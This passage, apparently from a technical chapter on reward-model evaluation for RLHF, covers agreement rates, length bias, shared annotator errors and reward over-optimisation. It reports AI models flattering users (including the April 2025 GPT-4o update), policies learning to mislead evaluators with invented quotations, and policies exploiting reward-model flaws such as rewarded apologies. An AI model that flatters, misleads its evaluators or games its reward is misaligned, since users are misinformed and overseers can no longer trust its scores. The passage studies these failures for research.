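Suppose 480 of the 600 pairs are easy, perhaps because one response ignores the question, and the model gets all of them right. It guesses on the other 120 and matches the annotators on 60, so the total is again 540. This model would be good at rejecting bad responses but useless for choosing between two decent ones, which is mostly what best-of-n sampling with a capable policy requires. A breakdown by difficulty would show this even in a test this small, since 60 matches out of 120 give an interval of roughly 41 to 59 percent.

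The team needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the reward model itself. It can use annotators' ratings of how much better the winner was or, if several people labelled each test pair, how often they agreed. It can also build the difficulty into the pairs. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and varies their style. In easy pairs the correct response is longer and more elaborately formatted, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect response has the more impressive style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested dozens of reward models on this and other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly.

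| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 93.9 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B) | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Gemma 2 27B) | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first row is the model that Nvidia trained on 6,766 comparisons. It did no better than guessing when the wrong answer looked more impressive, although its RewardBench score was close to 94. The model in the last row largely overcame this weakness, but it was trained on 26 million curated pairs. Liu and colleagues also found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same.

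Agreement also varies by subject. In June 2026, Li and colleagues compared the preferences of two reward models with the votes of Chatbot Arena users, leaving out ties. LM Arena, the company that runs the site, trained one, a 32-billion-parameter model, on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The Wilson intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates.

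| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model | 95% interval | Public model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 67–80 | 57.3% | 50–64 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 80–92 | 70.8% | 62–78 |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65–77 | 65.5% | 59–72 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 70–78 | 59.6% | 55–64 |

LM Arena's model agrees with about 75 percent of the votes across all 891 pairs. Agreement is close to that average in three domains and much higher in mathematics. The differences among the other three are small enough to be due to chance. The low rates also partly reflect disagreement among users, which limits how often any model could agree with the votes.

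The published rates don't include how often the two models disagreed. Even in the least favourable case, where they never missed the same pair, LM Arena's lead would be statistically significant in coding, mathematics and everyday requests. Its six-point lead in the other expert subjects could be noise. Yet when Li and colleagues used each model's scores to rank 18 language models in those subjects, the rank correlation with the public leaderboard was 0.87 for LM Arena's model and 0.25 for the public one. This comparison favours LM Arena's model, which learned from votes like those behind the leaderboard. But it shows that a difference too small for 200 pairs to detect reliably can still come with a large difference in usefulness.

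When a subject has few test pairs, a reward model can also look weak in it by chance. If the invented team divided its 600 pairs equally among six subjects, each measured agreement rate would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. Even if the true rate were 90 percent in every subject, the lowest of the six measured rates would average about 86 percent. Measuring a rate near 90 percent to within 5 points takes about 140 independent pairs per subject, and a rate near 70 percent takes over 320.

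### Length and other simple rules

An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows how well a trivial method does on the same pairs. If annotators preferred the longer response in 510 of the 600 test pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response would score 85 percent, and the reward model's 90 percent would be only 5 points better.

Suppose a reward model matches the annotators on 540 of 600 held-out pairs, and the annotators preferred the longer response in 510 of the 600. This doesn't prove that the model relies on length, since better answers are often longer. A more useful check is to measure agreement separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one did. The model might match 500 of the 510 labels in the first group (98 percent) but only 40 of the 90 in the second (44 percent).

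Reward models can agree with annotators much more often when the annotators chose the longer response. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. The chosen response was longer in 58 percent of the test pairs. A model built on Qwen2.5 7B agreed with 80.7 percent of the labels when the chosen response was longer and 56.9 percent when it was shorter. For a model built on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 80.9 and 47.6 percent, the second slightly worse than chance.

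The researchers then trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, and penalised the reward model for scores that this network could predict. The two rates for the Qwen model moved to 73.6 and 65.7 percent, while its overall agreement hardly changed, from 70.1 to 69.8 percent. The responses it picked in best-of-8 sampling were better than before, even after a correction for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward longer responses, an improvement that the overall agreement rate did not reflect.

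A correction for length bias can go too far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) started with a reward model that ordered 87.6 percent of RM-Bench's easy pairs correctly and 42.0 percent of the hard ones. A correction based on length alone reversed the bias, giving 46.3 percent on the easy pairs and 72.0 percent on the hard ones. It also cut the average score on *RewardBench 2* from 74.0 to 64.6. People sometimes prefer the longer answer, so a reward model that always penalizes length also gets some of their preferences wrong.

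Length also affects reward scores more in some settings than in others. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* found strong correlations between length and reward on several datasets. In *PIKA* (2025), a newer reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length influenced the model's scores but was not the main influence.

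### How much such cues explain

Oprea and Bâra tested length and three other cues in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), again on Anthropic's comparisons. They gave reward models extra inputs for a response's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how close its meaning was to the prompt's. Their best text-only model agreed with 72 percent of the labels. Agreement rose to 75 percent with length added, 78 percent with toxicity added and 83 percent with all four cues added.

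These gains show only what the cues add to a network that already reads the text, not how much of an ordinary reward model's agreement comes from simple cues. They are also surprisingly large, given that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal indicator marked over 70 percent of both. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to combinations of cues that are weak separately. But a refusal indicator that marks most responses is probably picking up something besides refusals, so the result needs repeating with better measures. A model trained on only the four cues would be a more direct baseline.

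Movva and colleagues come closer to such a baseline. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that described each pair of responses using about four features from a list of 32. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting" or "refuses user's request". They used a simple formula to predict the human choice from these features and compared it with a full reward model.

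They measured both by AUC, which here is the probability that a pair in which the first response won gets a higher prediction for the first response than a pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the reward model's gain that the features reproduce is

(AUC of features − 0.5) / (AUC of reward model − 0.5)

Across five datasets, the features achieved an average of 67 percent of the reward model's gain in AUC over chance. The share was 93 percent for Chatbot Arena, where the features' AUC was 0.700 and the reward model's was 0.716. It was 77 percent for PRISM and only 30 percent for Anthropic's data.

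The result shows that a short list of general habits can predict many human choices nearly as well as a large network can. It doesn't show that two thirds of a reward model's skill is superficial. Some of the features concern style, but others, such as giving concrete advice or presenting several sides of an argument, are part of what makes an answer good. The features could also predict the same choices as the reward model even if the reward model doesn't use them.

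When Movva and colleagues predicted choices from numerical summaries of the text, adding the prompt to the responses didn't consistently help. On Chatbot Arena, the AUC was 0.713 with the prompt and 0.712 without it. The responses may reveal enough of the prompt to make it redundant, but a test on which the prompt hardly matters can't show whether a reward model understands prompts. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on only the first 40 or 50 percent of each response did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on whole responses. What the models learned from the labels was mostly visible by the halfway point, so such a test is unlikely to show whether a model detects an error near the end.

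Cues that help predict which of two models' responses people will prefer may be of little use when both responses come from the same model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how features such as length, relevance and refusal language related to people's ratings in the first turn of a conversation, and found the strongest link for length. In later turns, people rated two responses from the same model, and the first-turn weights predicted their preference in only 54.8 percent of pairs. A policy's own samples also come from a single model, so a reward model that relies on such cues could do well on a test set with responses from many models but be of little help in improving the policy.

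### New pairs, prompts, annotators and models

The public 8-billion-parameter model that agreed with 57.3 percent of users' votes on coding scored 93.7 on RewardBench and 70.6 on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human choices. These tests differ in their prompts, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses, so a team has to change one of these at a time to find out which affects the scores most.

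The smallest change from the training data is to collect new pairs of responses to the same prompts. This test is easy, but it is relevant if the policy will also train on those prompts, because the reward model will then score only responses to them during reinforcement learning.

The invented team tested its reward model on 200 new prompts, but they came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result applies only to requests of that kind. *RMGAP* (2026) uses less familiar prompts. Each item has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that a language model wrote to suit it. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response is the best answer to one of the four prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked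 the responses in the same order would be right exactly half the time. The same public model averaged 70.0 percent, with 73.2 on safety questions and 65.9 on reasoning. It takes the prompt into account, but much less reliably than its RewardBench score suggests.

A team can check whether a reward model predicts the choices of new annotators by having people who supplied no training labels label the same test pairs. Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of this test for InstructGPT in 2022. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models agreed with 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators who had supplied training labels and 69.6 percent of those made by annotators who had not. The drop is small, but all of these people worked for the same company under the same instructions. The result shows that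 the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular annotators, but not how well they would predict the general public's choices.

*PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling everyone's labels fits the model to an average rater who may not match any actual person. Movva and colleagues examined Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label. Its annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted one model to people who had given few labels and tested it on people who had given many. Learning each new person's taste for lists from 16 of their conversations raised the AUC by about one point. The average gain is small because most people share the majority's taste, but the pooled model is repeatedly wrong about formatting for the minority.

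Whole populations can differ more than this. Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while Anthropic's annotators tended to prefer a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes, and it scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing gets 25 percent. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 training pairs that showed the dislike of refusals most strongly, the model scored 46.2 percent, and its other scores didn't change noticeably. Testing on held-out Arena votes could not have revealed the problem, because those votes favour the same unsafe answers.

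The last change is to the models that write the responses. *RewardBench 2* compares reward models on responses that eight language models wrote to 977 prompts. Each reward model slightly favoured responses from the language model it was built on, or from a close relative. A team may get different results if it tests its reward model on one family of language models and uses it on another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes more generally that a benchmark score can mislead when the policy's responses differ substantially from the benchmark's. The invented team could check this cheaply by generating new responses to the same 200 test prompts with the policy it plans to improve, and asking the same annotators to compare them. If agreement fell from 90 to 75 percent, the new responses would be the likely cause, since the prompts and annotators would not have changed. The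 team would have to repeat the check during training, because the policy's responses keep changing.

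## When annotators share the same mistakes

Tests of a reward model on new prompts, annotators and responses still compare it with human labels, so they cannot reveal a mistake that most annotators make. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Agreement between annotators measures only the reliability of preference labels, not their validity, which depends on whether the chosen response is better in the way the developer cares about.

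### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose one response in each of the 600 test pairs is truly better, and 60 of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are random, a reward model that always picks the better response agrees with 90 percent of the labels, and no model can do better on average.

Now suppose every annotator mislabels the same 60 of the 600 pairs because the worse response sounds more confident. A reward model that has learned the same preference for confident responses can match all 600 labels and score 100 percent, although it is wrong on 60 pairs. A model that is right on every pair still scores 90 percent, so a team that chose by agreement rate would pick the worse model.

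| | 10% random errors | 10% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 82% | 100% |
| Wrong majority labels with three annotators | 2.8% | 10% |
| Agreement rate of a model that is always right | 90% | 90% |
| Highest agreement rate a model can expect | 90% | 100% |

The last two rows use single labels. Taking the majority vote of several annotators removes most of the random errors but none of the shared ones, and it makes the label more likely to be wrong on pairs where most people prefer the worse response. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the worse response, a single label is wrong 60 percent of the time and a majority of five is wrong 68 percent of the time.

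The invented reward model's 540 matches therefore say little about how often it picks the truly better response. Suppose 60 labels are wrong and the model repeats c of those errors. It is then right on 540 − c of its matches. It is also right on the 60 − c pairs where it disagreed with a wrong label, which gives

(540 − c) + (60 − c) = 600 − 2c

correct choices. If it repeats none of the errors, it is right on all 600 pairs. If it repeats all of them, it is right on 480, or 80 percent. Its agreement rate is 90 percent either way.

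### Summaries that beat the human ones

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with the same annotators who supplied its training labels was "perilous". A good result would show that the model had learned to match those annotators' judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

One summariser trained on human comparisons, for example, learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary for 55 percent of the posts and 60 percent of the articles.

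The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers found 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries accurate. Checking for copying is also much quicker than checking facts, and the researchers suspected that some annotators relied on it. A reward model that learned the same shortcut would do well on held-out labels from these annotators.

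### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked whether annotators favored it in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

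No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also improved a response's chances.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with a persuasive false response that agreed with the user, chosen from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so the false response may have scored higher partly because it was fuller. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45 percent of the time.

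Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each false response with a correction that included an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users in the prompts, so flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes. Some of them probably couldn't tell which response was true.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92 percent of 299 examples. The table shows how often the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and how often it agreed less. The gaps are in percentage points,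 and the last column covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared where the user's claim was valid. The large gap for Chatbot Arena on invalid moral claims is more worrying. A reward model that favored responses that agreed with users on those claims would match held-out Arena votes more often and Community Alignment votes slightly less often.

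Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. That may explain some of the contrast, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

OpenAI met a similar problem in a product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the company's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company put more weight on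 the users' approval.

The trial could not independently check the thumbs ratings, because both measured whether users liked the answers. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model can learn annotators' shared preference for answers that agree with the user, and that training a policy against the reward model can strengthen this preference. But preference labels may not be the source of most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent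 of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

These models were trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result may not apply to every method. Sharma and colleagues had also found that models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. They noted that a reward model with a strong preference against sycophancy should have removed it, but Claude 2's reward model did not.

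### Answers that sound right

Annotators also trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in confident answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

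Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers recruited in the same way passed more than 97 percent of the attention checks and agreed fairly well on factual errors (AC1 of 0.64). Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured shared error more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run their own tests on it, and in a pilot study people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark predicted their verdicts better than correctness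 did, with a correlation of 0.59.

If the students had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. So most of their agreement must have come from something other than correctness, probably their habit of testing only simple cases. A reward model trained on such verdicts could predict new ones well by learning which programs handle simple inputs.

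Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one policy to write programs and two to answer questions about long stories, and compared how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
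| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate. On the story questions, they learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments, and people had only three minutes to check them.

The training had serious faults, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the policy saw extracts too short to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. They reran one setting with a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

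The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, whose participants did have access to the passage. That study's results still suggest that people under time pressure often accept a false answer when it is argued well.

### Faulty labels in Anthropic's data

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, re-annotated Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, known as HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged each pair four times without using the original label, and the researchers sorted the pairs into six types:

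- "Same": GPT-4 chose the same response as the original annotator at least three times.
- "Opposite": it chose the other response at least three times.
- "Vague": its four judgments split evenly.
- "Toxic": the response the annotator had chosen was toxic.
- "Repetitive": the two responses were identical.
- "Empty": one of the responses was blank.

They kept the first two types as reliable data and removed the rest. "Repetitive" pairs lower even a perfect model's agreement rate, because a reward model gives identical responses the same score and the strict definition counts every tie as a mismatch. "Toxic" pairs are more dangerous, because a reward model raises its agreement rate by preferring the toxic response.

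The best of the ten reward models tested agreed with 80.2 percent of the labels in the cleaned mixed test set, and the worst agreed with 46.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. But this re-annotation replaces people's errors with GPT-4's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), several newer language models chose sycophantic responses about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose them about half the time. The human may therefore have been right about an "opposite" pair. Removing "vague" pairs also makes the test easier.

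### When the annotators' choice is the target

All of this assumes that one response can be better than another regardless of which one people choose, which may not be true for matters of taste. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy to continue stories in a "positive and happy" way, using 5,000 human comparisons. Annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time. They also preferred it 77 percent of the time to a policy trained on an outside standard, a classifier built from product reviews. The goal was text that people find happy, so their choices were the right measure, and in a task like this agreement with annotators is nearly the same as validity.

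Agreement with annotators is evidence of what users want only if the annotators resemble the users and their first reactions match what users would want on reflection. GPT-4o's flattery pleased people who tried it briefly, but OpenAI decided it was not what users needed. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect unbiased feedback on subjective preferences and values.

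The defence fails for questions of fact. If most annotators believed that Jacob Zuma was still South Africa's president, a reward model that agreed with them would be wrong. It also fails for code, because a program that crashes on large inputs is faulty even if no annotator tested it on them. Long research reports are harder to classify. Taste is a fair guide to a report's structure and style, which a reader can judge in a few minutes. But checking whether dozens of sources support its claims may take hours, and annotators who skip that check are mostly choosing the report that looks better researched.

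Most requests to a general assistant involve both taste and fact. A single agreement rate across all of them can't show whether a reward model has learned annotators' preferred tone or their factual mistakes.

### Remedies

A sensible start is to judge correctness separately from preference. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, experts first said whether each response was correct and then which one they preferred. If exactly one was correct, it was labeled the better one. The experts often disagreed at first, so the researchers told them to focus on major, objective errors.

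Separate questions help only if annotators can answer them. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers a yes-or-no question about factual errors, and a confident tone still misled them. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. For code and other tasks with known answers, a team can check the answers instead of asking for opinions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

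Warnings can help people notice errors if the warnings are accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people could accept or reject statements from an AI system they worked with. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to all the wrong statements and no others, acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. But the researchers had to know which statements were wrong to place these warnings. When the warnings were based on the system's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 flagged statements were correct, and people became no better at telling correct statements from wrong ones.

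Tools that help annotators can also introduce shared errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had already filled in. They tended slightly to under-report its mistakes, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

A team that already knows about a bias can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied biases toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of reward model training data, when only one of two responses had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The researchers rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of these pairs. After further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, they disagreed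 on 32.5 percent, while their RewardBench scores stayed about the same. New human labels could expose these faults because people mostly didn't share them. Such labels would be much less useful against a mistake that the new annotators also make.

To find errors of that kind, a team needs experts with enough time and the right tools to check the test labels. The pairs they check need to include some of the 540 on which the reward model and the annotators agreed, not only the 60 on which they disagreed, because all the errors that the model has copied are among the 540. If it had copied 60 errors, a random sample of 100 of those pairs would contain about 11 of them.

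## Why small errors can grow when a model is optimised

Even if every label in the held-out set were correct, the 600 pairs would contain only ordinary responses, the kind a language model writes before it is optimised. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both lead to responses with very high scores. A response can score that highly because it is very good or because it is badly overrated, and a test on typical pairs contains few examples of either.

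The harm from errors depends on which responses they affect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes every score wrong but doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling picks.

### When errors are unrelated to quality

In the most favourable realistic case, the score is true quality plus an error, both follow a normal distribution, and the error is independent of the quality. Let a be the reward model's accuracy, the share of random pairs in which the truly better response gets the higher score. Accuracy then determines the correlation between score and quality:

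correlation = sin(π(a − ½))

where π is the number 3.14159. To see why, take the difference in quality and the difference in score for a random pair. The reward model orders the pair correctly when these two numbers have the same sign. Two correlated normal variables behave like one random point on a plane, measured along two directions. The cosine of the angle between the directions is the correlation, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The measurements have opposite signs in two wedges, each as wide as that angle. At 90 percent accuracy, the wedges must cover 10 percent of the full circle, so each is 18 degrees wide, and the cosine of 18 degrees is 0.95.

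Responses that score s standard deviations above average are then, on average, 0.95 × s standard deviations above average in quality, so best-of-n sampling keeps about 95 percent of the gain a perfect judge would give. The best of 100 responses is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the one the reward model scores highest is 2.39 better. At 75 percent accuracy, best-of-n sampling would still keep 71 percent of the gain.

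The reward model's scores exaggerate the improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues derive a formula in which quality rises on average by 0.90 points for every point that the score rises, because optimisation partly selects answers that the reward model overrates by chance. But quality never falls, so more optimisation always helps.

### A flaw in one response out of a hundred

Suppose 1 percent of responses have a flaw that makes them bad, such as an invented but impressive citation, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. It is still 90 percent accurate on pairs without a flawed response. About 2 percent of random pairs contain one, so the overall accuracy drops only to about 88 percent. In a test of 600 pairs, about 12 would contain the flaw, and the drop would be smaller than the test's margin of error.

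A single response has a 1 percent chance of containing the flaw, but with best-of-100 sampling the chance that at least one response has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The reward model picks a flawed response whenever there is one. The table assumes that flawed responses are 3 standard deviations worse than average.

| Responses drawn | Chance of drawing a flawed one | Average quality of the choice if no response had the flaw | Average quality with the flaw |
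|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.39 | −1.03 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.08 | −3.00 |

Quality improves up to about ten draws and then falls, and at 100 draws it is worse than that of a single random response. The reward model's average score rises throughout. Its accuracy on random pairs stays at 88 percent because that figure doesn't depend on the number of draws.

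*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an even smaller example, with only three responses. Two are common, and the reward model orders them correctly. The third is the worst and has a probability of 2 percent, but the reward model gives it the highest score. The rewards look informative on common responses, but optimisation still shifts probability towards the worst one.

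*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

### How far the policy has moved

The number of draws measures how hard best-of-n sampling optimises, but reinforcement learning has no such number. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for both. With π now standing for the policy and ρ for the language model it started from, the divergence for a prompt x is

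KL(π, ρ) = average of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π

The divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero if each response has the same probability under both models. If the policy always gave one response that the starting model gives 1 percent of the time, the divergence would be the natural log of 100, or about 4.6.

For best-of-n sampling, let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a u near 1 more often, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n, the divergence is

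log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 for 10 responses, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that these values are only upper bounds, though researchers had long treated the formula as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when the model always gives the better one. The formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is close to exact when every response is so improbable that the same one almost never appears twice among the n samples, as with long texts.

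A small divergence can still carry a large risk. If 1 percent of the original model's responses had a flaw, a policy that produces the flaw every time can have a divergence of only 4.6 nats. If one in a million responses had the flaw, the divergence can be as low as 13.8 nats.

### Over-optimisation with a known true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues also used their gold reward model, which stood in for human judgment, to measure how true quality changes during optimisation. The gold model came from InstructGPT and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels had no random noise. They optimised a GPT-3 policy against each of the smaller proxy models trained on these labels, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy changed.

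The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and γ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2γ), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

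The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so quality fell more slowly. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality. KL divergence can therefore show how much one method has optimised a model, but it's a poor way to compare two methods. When the two were compared at equal proxy scores, their curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

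Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, for example, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The team had seen policies do this in other experiments. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because quality would keep rising with such errors.

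The experiment treats the gold model's judgment as correct by definition, so it leaves out the mistakes that annotators share, which optimisation can also exploit. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of networks, so they may have shared weaknesses that the gold score couldn't reveal.

The same pattern appears in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading rubrics. A policy trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder benchmark until about step 240, when it scored 31.2 percent. By step 600 its score had fallen, although the training reward had risen to 72 percent. On science questions, the score fell 22 points from its peak.

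Average true quality can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common, so someone who tracks only the average can miss the failure. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in robot training, where the robots completed more tasks overall but made one mistake more often.

### What a small average error can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They measure the result by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and take the maximum and minimum over all possible policies:

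regret(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. If the best possible average is 8, the worst is −2 and a policy averages 6, its regret is 0.2.

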